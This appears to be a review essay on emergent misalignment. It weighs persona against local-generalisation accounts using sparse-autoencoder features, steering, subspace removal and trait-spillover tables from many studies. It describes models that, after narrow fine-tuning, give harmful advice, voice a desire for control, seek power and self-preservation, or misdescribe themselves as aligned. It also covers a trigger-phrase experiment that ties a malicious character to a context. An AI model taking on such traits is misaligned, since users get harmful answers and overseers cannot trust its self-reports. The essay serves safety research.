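*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) looked for that connection inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 2.1 million. The autoencoder learned these features from the model's activations on pre-training text, so they did not come from the harmful fine-tuning.

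They then used 44 test prompts to compare how active the features were before and after fine-tuning on incorrect answers. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. In pre-training text, the most effective feature is usually active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the OpenAI researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature.

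Adding this feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. In the main comparison, the change in the feature's activity separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, a level at which the usual test found no misalignment.

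The persona account predicted these results. The local account is also consistent with them if many separate changes act through the same feature, as the rude model's three habits shared one number.

Some of the paper's other results are harder to reconcile with a single persona. Several of the ten features concern sarcasm or satire. Steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by any one feature.

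Wang and colleagues suggest that pre-training teaches a model several misaligned personas, and that fine-tuning amplifies those that make the bad examples more probable. Alternatively, there may be a single persona that the dictionary has split into several features. The features' directions are more similar to each other than those of random features, but they are not equivalent.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning, and random features had almost no effect. In Gemma 2, however, the three strongest features produced distinct kinds of answer: fantasies of being worshipped, rigid views about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation. Some of the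 features that best caused misalignment also failed to suppress it consistently in fine-tuned models. These results suggest that several partly independent features control misalignment, rather than a single one.

### Do different datasets lead to the same place?

Soligo and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for convergence. They found a misalignment direction by comparing a fine-tuned model's activations for misaligned and aligned answers. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many misaligned models more aligned. Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. According to *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), Soligo and colleagues also found that the shared direction was already present in the chat model.

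The persona account predicted this convergence, since different kinds of bad advice should all point to the same sort of author. But Soligo and colleagues also found narrower directions for specific kinds of misalignment, and some small components of a fine-tuned model seemed to specialise in one kind. A general direction might therefore be an average of several specific ones.

The models may also share some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a small model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads by how much each contributed to the misalignment direction, and three heads were in the top five for all three models.

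They next replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. The percentage of misaligned answers fell in every case:

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

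The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another, which restored on average 59 to 119 percent of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. The test used only nine prompts, but the random controls make it good evidence of shared causes within this model.

The local account can still explain the overlap, because all three datasets consist of harmful advice in reply to ordinary questions. Training on such similar material might change the same components even without a persona. A stronger test of convergence would require training data of a different form.

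### Character as a latent variable

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, describe character as a "latent control variable" that the model acquires in fine-tuning and that governs its responses across tasks. They add that it may not be the only such variable behind misalignment.

To test this, they had another model answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance in one of three characters: evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. They fine-tuned two models on the answers. Each model showed its trained character in the other domains, and training on the evil answers hardly affected general knowledge. Models trained on merely incorrect advice declined in general knowledge, but their misalignment stayed near zero.

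This is weaker support for the persona account than it seems. The evil training data came from a model instructed to show malice in every answer, so the common character was already in the data. A model could learn a malicious tone as a set of general writing habits. The near-zero result for incorrect advice also means that the effect Betley and colleagues discovered barely appeared in these experiments, so we can't learn much from them about why it appears elsewhere.

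In the most useful experiment, Su and colleagues trained models on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a trigger phrase and 500 harmless answers to the same prompts without it. The models then showed the trained character strongly when the phrase was present and at close to its usual level otherwise. Fine-tuning can therefore tie a broad character to a particular context, as the looser persona account requires.

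They acknowledge that their evidence from inside the models is correlational. Activity along an "evil" direction rose with evil behaviour, but they did not intervene on that direction.

### Removing the persona before it can form

Nadaf does intervene, and looks for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Many of the earlier experiments took a direction from a misaligned model, but that direction may be a result of the fine-tuning, so it can't easily show what caused the misalignment.

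Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the wording was identical, the difference between the activations reflected how the speaker had been described. Nadaf collected these differences in four domains, including code and sports, and summarised each domain's differences with a four-dimensional subspace.

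The subspaces overlapped considerably, with an average of 0.513 between two domains, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.00078 for random subspaces in the model's 5,120 dimensions. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801, so Nadaf checked whether the persona was simply a style. About 82 percent of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on narrow bad data. The rate of misaligned answers was 27.7 percent without the intervention and 0.0 percent with it. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions gave a rate of 27.5 percent. Removing the persona subspace also made the answers slightly more coherent, so the drop in misalignment isn't due to the model producing nonsense.

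Adding the persona to the original model, without fine-tuning, had the opposite effect. As the strength increased, the misalignment rate rose from 0.0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent, while at least 98 percent of the answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment at any of these strengths.

These results are the strongest evidence for a single cause. The persona account predicted that the relevant structure would exist beforehand, that removing it would prevent misalignment, and that adding it alone would cause misalignment. None of these predictions follows from a local account in which the changes share no common pathway.

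These results call for caution, though, because they all come from one model of one size. The "persona" also has several dimensions, which could encode one character or several. The random control may be too easy to pass, since a random subspace of a few dimensions contains on average only about a thousandth of the variation in the activations, while the persona subspace may contain far more. Nadaf did not test a random subspace that contained as much variation as the persona subspace.

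The most serious difficulty is that the model no longer learned the narrow behaviour either, and its score for following the bad training examples fell from 0.902 to 0.000. If it never learned to give bad advice in the trained domain, there was nothing to spread to other domains, so both accounts predict no broad misalignment. Nadaf points out that the two measures aren't independent, since both come from the same alignment scores. But the result can't show that the subspace is responsible specifically for the spread, because the subspace might be responsible for the ability to portray a bad character at all.

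Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment. If a single persona produced all the harmful answers, this should have removed most of them. The remaining misalignment could have other causes, or intervening after fine-tuning could be less effective than intervening earlier. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

Nadaf also tested whether apparent intent has an effect. The first training step on insecure code shifted the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose, as the persona account predicts. But a first step on harmless chat shifted it further than either. After full training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for the educational models. So the control that originally suggested a persona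 did not work as expected in this model.

### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They collected 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each prompt were from the average activations for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score its answers for "evilness".

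The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. It was only −0.07 in the models before fine-tuning, so the nearby prompts had not already been getting more evil answers.

The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, although the pattern held across many layers. For the three advice datasets, the nearby prompts tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. For insecure code, the correlation with distance appeared even though the nearby prompts didn't tend to be more open-ended.

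In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict individual questions' alignment scores, and accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variance. They add that if the original model alone determined these scores, every dataset would produce nearly the same pattern across questions. The patterns varied more than that between datasets, which is evidence against the strict persona model with fixed proportions.

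The local account predicted the effect of distance. The looser persona account can also accommodate it, because a persona that becomes active in proportion to similarity would produce the same correlation. The trigger experiment by Su and colleagues shows that a persona's activation can depend on context in this way, but not that it does in ordinary emergent misalignment.

Li and colleagues tried to rule out a persona by creating one deliberately. They instructed four models to be evil, or showed them eight examples of evil answers, and measured the effect of distance again:

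| How the model became evil | Average correlation with distance | Range across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.66 to 0.69 |
| Eight examples of evil answers | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.77 |

They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a general switch to an evil persona. This is a fair objection to the idea of a persona that is equally active everywhere. But an instruction to be evil applies to every question, so there is no reason for its effect to depend on distance from unrelated training data. The effect of a persona learned from particular examples could depend on how close a question is to those examples. In one of the four models, Olmo, the instruction also produced as strong a distance effect as fine-tuning did.

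Distance also fails where the local account might be expected to do well. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question, the evilness of the answers varied greatly, but distance barely predicted which additions mattered. A direction fitted separately to each fine-tuned model's scores worked better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. Similarity may therefore explain differences between topics better than differences between versions of the same question.

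### When the directions stop matching

The same researchers also tested convergence in a way that the three advice datasets did not allow. They rewrote some of the training data in a new format while keeping its content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into a computer function that returned the same advice. Models trained on the code versions were on average about half as misaligned as those trained on the advice versions.

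They then compared the misalignment directions of models trained on different data. One dataset consisted of harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
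| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Bad medical advice and odd musical tastes gave almost the same direction when both were in chat form, even though the topics have little in common. Bad medical advice in two different formats gave less similar directions, so much of the earlier convergence could come from the shared format. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports low similarity between misalignment directions from different domains, but it studies misalignment caused by harmless data.

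The local account predicted that the directions would diverge. Someone who favours a persona can explain the divergence by saying that the directions are impure. Haseeb and Tahir warn that misaligned and aligned answers may also differ in content or style. The insecure-code direction could therefore combine a common persona with a large coding component, which would lower its cosine similarity with the others.

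Li and colleagues therefore tested the effect of removing the directions. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this rate to 1.30 percent, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model instead raised it to 15.28 percent.

If both directions carried the same harmful persona, removing either should have reduced misalignment, so the increase is good evidence against a universal misalignment direction. The increase is also unexpected under the local account, because removing a direction unrelated to the medical model's misalignment should have made little difference. The insecure-code direction may have contributed to harmless answers in the medical model, or removing it may have disrupted the model in some other way. A comparison with random directions would help distinguish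 these explanations, but the published comparison includes only the two misalignment directions.

### Overlapping features

Minegishi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the missing connection between insecure code and harmful answers elsewhere. Language models seem to represent more features than their activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours a little. If training raises the activation by an amount $a$ along one direction, the reading along another direction at an angle $\phi$ to it rises by

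$$a\cos\phi.$$

If the feature directions for careless advice and threats have a cosine similarity of 0.3, for example, raising the careless-advice feature by 10 would also raise the threat feature by 3, even if no training example contained a threat. According to Vetter and colleagues' summary of the findings, datasets whose features lie close to toxic features are more likely to cause emergent misalignment.

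The local account predicted this result without assuming that the model infers anything about an author. But the persona account can also easily explain it, because one of the nearby features might be the toxic persona. Training could then reach the persona through this overlap, and the persona would explain why so many kinds of harmful behaviour follow.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, combine the two accounts in this way. In models from the Qwen2.5 family, they find a persona direction that is causal and partly shared, but not a single universal axis. When they copied it into a model that shared only pre-training with the source, 2.8 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions. Removing a model's own direction cut misalignment from 21 to 10 percent.

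Whether fine-tuning uses this persona depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt trained a model with 32 billion parameters on insecure code. It gave misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time when they used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters, and 0.3 percent of the time when they trained all the parameters on identical data. Their explanation is that a method with little capacity relies on the persona as a shortcut to fit the bad examples, whereas a method with more capacity can learn the narrow task directly, at least when that task is far from the harmful behaviour in the model's representations. Neither simple account predicts this difference, since the examples have the same content and provide the same evidence about their author in both cases.

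They also tried steering a model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice. The misalignment rate rose from about 24 to 50 percent, though it should have fallen if the direction simply produced the misalignment. Steering along random directions caused no such increase, and the result held in three training runs. One explanation, which Nadaf attributes to them, is that training compensates for the steering by moving the model further towards the persona. If so, the direction does matter, but steering against it during training could increase misalignment instead of preventing it.

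### Different kinds of misaligned model

A single persona should also make a model's behaviour match how it describes itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned the same model on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it resembled an aligned or misaligned AI system.

The versions trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description 96 to 100 percent of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned description every time but still gave many harmful answers. The legal version gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 92 percent of the questions. When asked to recognise its own answers, it also tended to label the harmful ones as not its own.

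Format alone can't explain this split, because the legal data are advice too. One persona can't easily explain it either. A supporter of the persona explanation could propose two personas, one openly malicious and one that presents itself as harmless, but that abandons the claim that a single variable is enough. In an early analysis of the activations, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-description were nearly perpendicular within each model. Classifiers trained on one model worked well on the others, which suggests that the models share both representations.

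Fine-tuning might also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the ends of the scale 19 percent of the time before fine-tuning, 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code. Its answers as any one person also became less consistent. A model could become misaligned this way without adopting one stable new character, although both changes could occur in the same model.

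There is also some doubt about how stable the effect is. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 35 training steps on correct health advice nearly eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused. A single persona would explain why unrelated data worked so quickly. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces a similarly fast recovery in its own experiments largely to differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

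Domingues and colleagues point out that supporters of each account have used different data, models and training methods, so nobody has compared the accounts under the same conditions. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets with the same settings and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed greatly in which behaviours had increased. Because every model was fine-tuned on every dataset, the scores could also be used to measure how far the behaviours depart from the fixed proportions that a single persona would produce.

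## Training one trait and measuring the others

In the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, one component accounts for 77.5 percent of the variance in how the eight kinds of misbehaviour changed. But they chose their datasets because the datasets cause emergent misalignment, so it isn't surprising that many bad behaviours rose together. A broader test is to raise one trait at a time, including harmless traits, and measure all the others.

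The results form a spillover table. Each row is a trait that researchers deliberately raised, each column is a trait they measured afterwards, and each entry is the spillover, the change in the measured trait. A correlation table has one number per pair of traits, but a spillover table has two, because training a model to boast might make it reckless even if training it to be reckless doesn't make it boast. Each entry also compares a model with itself before training, so fixed differences between models, such as size, can't produce the pattern, although they could with the questionnaires.

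### What one hidden variable predicts

If every effect passes through a single hidden variable, spillovers follow the same fixed proportions as in the strict persona account of emergent misalignment. When training on trait A moves the variable by $a_A$ and each unit of movement changes trait B by $b_B$, the spillover is

$$S(A\to B)=a_A\,b_B.$$

Within a row, $a_A$ stays the same, so all the rows are proportional. Here is an example in which training on boasting, flattery and risk-taking moves the variable by 2, 1 and 0.5, and the three traits respond with strengths 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6:

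| Trained trait | Change in boasting | Change in flattery | Change in risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boasting | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Flattery | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Risk-taking | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

Each row is half the one above it. The table is asymmetric, since training on boasting raises risk-taking by 1.2 but training on risk-taking raises boasting by only 0.4. Asymmetry alone therefore doesn't rule out a single cause. The table would be symmetric only if training on each trait changed the hidden variable in proportion to how strongly that trait responds to it.

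A single cause still limits the asymmetry. The spillovers from boasting to flattery, flattery to risk-taking and risk-taking to boasting multiply to 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The spillovers in the reverse direction multiply to 1.2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.24. The two products must match because each contains every $a$ and every $b$ once.

If training on each trait raises that trait through the hidden variable, each trait's $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, so training on A can't raise B while training on B lowers A.

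The example is unrealistic in that training on flattery raises boasting more than it raises flattery. Real training usually also teaches the target trait directly, which increases the diagonal entries of the table, so a fair test of whether the rows are proportional should leave out the diagonal. Direct teaching also weakens the rule about signs, because the target trait can rise even if the hidden variable lowers it.

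Some networks also pass the test. In the mutualism simulation, raising the limit of any one ability raises all the others by the same amount, so the rows are proportional outside the diagonal. A chain of four traits fails because its rows are not proportional. If each trait passes half of its change to the next in either direction, raising the first trait changes the middle two by 0.5 and 0.25, while raising the last changes them by 0.25 and 0.5.

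### Twenty-four traits in three models

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, built spillover tables for 24 traits, including narcissism, cooperation, power-seeking and claiming to be sentient. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before training as an assistant) and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

Hunter and colleagues raised each trait in up to four ways. They asked for it in a system prompt, put eight examples of it in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on 50 examples, or used reinforcement learning to reward answers that showed it. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. The researchers converted the scores to log-odds, which stretches the ends of the scale, and divided the log-odds by their standard deviation across questions. They excluded 24 of the 240 runs because those runs had barely raised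 the intended trait. In the remaining runs, the other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the intended one.

To look for hidden variables, the researchers pooled the successful runs from all four methods, subtracted each method's average effect, and applied factor analysis to 19 of the traits. Three factors accounted for about half the variance. One combines narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy. Another has agreeableness and care for the user at one end and punitiveness at the other. The third combines honesty and humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics.

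This is evidence against a single hidden variable. Subtracting the average effect wouldn't have concealed such a variable, because the rows would still be proportional, with $a_A$ measured from its average. The evidence from any single method is weaker. When Hunter and colleagues used only the fine-tuning runs that raised a trait, the data supported just one or two factors, but with 14 to 18 runs per model they could easily have missed a third.

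The three factors were nearly the same in all three models, with loading similarities of at least 0.92, where 1 is identical and shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58. Some of this agreement may come from using the same training examples and the same judge for all three models. Hunter and colleagues also caution that their factor names describe the traits with the highest loadings, not a shared construct. Self-preservation hardly loaded on any factor (its strongest loading was −0.07), although training on harmless traits raised it more often than any other concerning trait.

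### Symmetry and the choice of method

Hunter and colleagues also tried to predict spillover. The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of prediction and the actual results of fine-tuning:

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning other models on the same trait | 0.71 |
| Asking for the trait in a system prompt | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
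| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

The last row means that the effect of A on B poorly predicted the effect of B on A. For example, training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. With reinforcement learning, the corresponding correlation was 0.56. Neither correlation is evidence for a common cause over a network, or the reverse, because either explanation can produce symmetric or asymmetric tables.

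The difference between methods is more informative. If raising a trait moved just one internal variable, the method should affect only how far it moved, and the two tables should have the same pattern. Their correlation is 0.42, much lower than this predicts, even allowing for some noise. Perhaps the model picks up incidental habits of style from the fine-tuning examples, which mostly came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas reinforcement learning selects among the model's own answers.

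Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their examples never show just one trait, so they can't cleanly separate the effects of the data from the properties of the model. In an earlier version of the experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on neutral answers from three other models. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers, with correlations of 0.90, 0.71 and 0.38, though the lowest was no better than chance. They also ran each training experiment with only one random seed, and some of their traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, are related by definition and would be expected to move together.

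### Drift

Much of the spillover doesn't depend on which trait is the target. Hunter and colleagues call this drift and measure it as the average effect of fine-tuning on all the other traits. This average contains no information from the run it is meant to predict, yet it correlates with the results at 0.58.

In Qwen3.5-9B, the average run raised claims of sentience by 0.72 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, and lowered care for the user by 0.99. Fine-tuning on data with no intended trait moved all three in the same directions, but by smaller amounts. The drift was towards the base model, and across the 24 traits it had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant. Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any fine-tuning partly undoes the assistant's earlier training.

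We should account for drift when interpreting the most alarming results. Training on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 0.84 across the three models, but the average run on one of those models raised it by 0.56, so a good part of the effect may have nothing to do with cooperation.

Drift can also produce the same pattern as a single hidden concept. If a given trait changes by the same amount in every run, all the rows are identical and therefore proportional. The common cause would then be the loss of earlier training, not a persona that the examples suggest. It therefore matters that Hunter and colleagues removed the average effect before looking for factors.

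They also fine-tuned 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base using an earlier set of traits, and measured how each version's activations on neutral prompts had shifted from the original model's. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, and a shared component made up about half the length of each shift. After they removed it, supposedly opposite traits were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs. Of the six behavioural factors in that version of the experiment, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would explain. A factor that summarises behaviour well may therefore have no matching direction in the activations, at least in the layers they examined.

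Spillover doesn't require a persona at all. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, explain it through shared parameters. If fine-tuning changes the parameters by a small amount $\Delta$, the answer to another question changes by approximately

$$g\cdot\Delta,$$

where $g$ lists how sensitive that answer is to each parameter. The answer stays the same only if $g$ and $\Delta$ are perpendicular. They prove, for a standard squared-error objective and small parameter changes, that if the sensitivities for the training examples and the other questions overlap enough, some spillover is unavoidable.

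This could explain why even neutral data change a model's traits. But the theorem gives a minimum size for the total change and doesn't predict which traits will rise. Its guarantee also weakens as the number of training examples grows, and Awasthi and colleagues tested it on linear and simple non-linear models, not language models. A persona could also be why the sensitivities overlap, so the two explanations are compatible.

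### Spillover from steering

Steering can produce the same kind of table without training. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and measured the effects on 67. One pattern, ranging from minimal answers to more initiative, longer explanations and more examples, accounted for about 64 percent of the variance. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that steering towards five traits mostly moved the model along one axis, from asking to acting.

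In ordinary text, without steering, the leading pattern in the correlations among the same 67 behaviours accounted for only 9 to 10 percent of the variance. Steering therefore reveals or creates the dominant pattern, and correlations between ordinary answers would have missed it. The pattern remained after Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, so it isn't just the judge's response to length.

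A single hidden variable still doesn't explain all the effects. About half of the individually significant effects came mostly from something other than the leading pattern. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A single hidden variable can't produce opposite signs if each behaviour's own increase also comes through that variable. Nearly all of the opposite signs held up when Ong and colleagues retested them, so they are good evidence against the simplest common-cause model.

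### The Persona Selection Model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Claude's maker Anthropic, offers the best-developed theory of why traits spread. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, when it learns to predict large amounts of text. On this theory, later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished system behaves.

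They treat each training example as evidence. If the Assistant gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, characters likely to respond that way gain weight:

$$P(\text{persona}\mid x,y)\propto P(y\mid x,\text{persona})\,P(\text{persona}).$$

To predict how training on an example will affect a model, we ask what sort of person would give that answer, as in the persona account of training on insecure code.

In the formal statement of the persona selection model, training leaves a distribution over Assistant personas, which the context of a conversation narrows further, so the theory doesn't require a single hidden variable. It explicitly does not include the claims that the Assistant is one coherent persona in every context or that the Assistant's traits explain everything the system does.

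We can work out what such a distribution implies for a spillover table. Let $t_B(k)$ be the level of trait B in persona $k$, and let training on A change that persona's weight by $\Delta w_A(k)$. If behaviour is the weighted average of the personas,

$$S(A\to B)=\sum_k\Delta w_A(k)\,t_B(k).$$

With only two personas, one gains whatever weight the other loses. The spillover is then the weight transferred times the difference between the personas in trait B, which is again $a_Ab_B$. Each extra persona can add one more hidden variable, so three factors need at least four personas. Hunter and colleagues' factors are therefore inconsistent with a simple switch between a good and a bad character, but not with Marks and colleagues' theory.

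That flexibility makes the theory harder to test, since with enough personas the sum can fit any table. Its testable claim is that the personas come from pre-training and resemble people and characters in the text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the first part, because trait directions found early in pre-training still steered the model after all its later training.

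The spillover results give some support to the second. Correlations between human traits predicted fine-tuning spillover at 0.32, and at 0.41 for the pairs with the strongest expected relationships. Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, as one might expect from a character that believes it has experiences to lose. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the theory is "directionally correct".

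They also call it far from exhaustive. Cooperation training lowered agreeableness and care for the user, the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology. Claude's forecasts were not clearly better when Hunter and colleagues told it to reason from the theory than when they gave it no theory. Drift was a better predictor than human personality, and the direction of the drift has no obvious connection with the character each set of examples portrays. Perhaps fine-tuning weakens the evidence from the Assistant's earlier training and lets older personas return, but the updating rule doesn't explain why neutral examples should do that.

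The effect of the training method is also unexplained. A supporter of the theory could reply that demonstrations and rewards provide different evidence about the Assistant, even when both target cooperation. That would be a prediction only if the supporter specified in advance what evidence each method provides.

Even a fully persona-based model might show a trait that none of its personas has. The persona selection model illustrates this with an assistant trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The assistant could usually simulate a character, Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. The assistant as a whole would be deceptive even though neither character would be lying. A researcher who measured only the answers might attribute the deception to a dishonest persona, when it came from the rule for switching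 between two honest ones.
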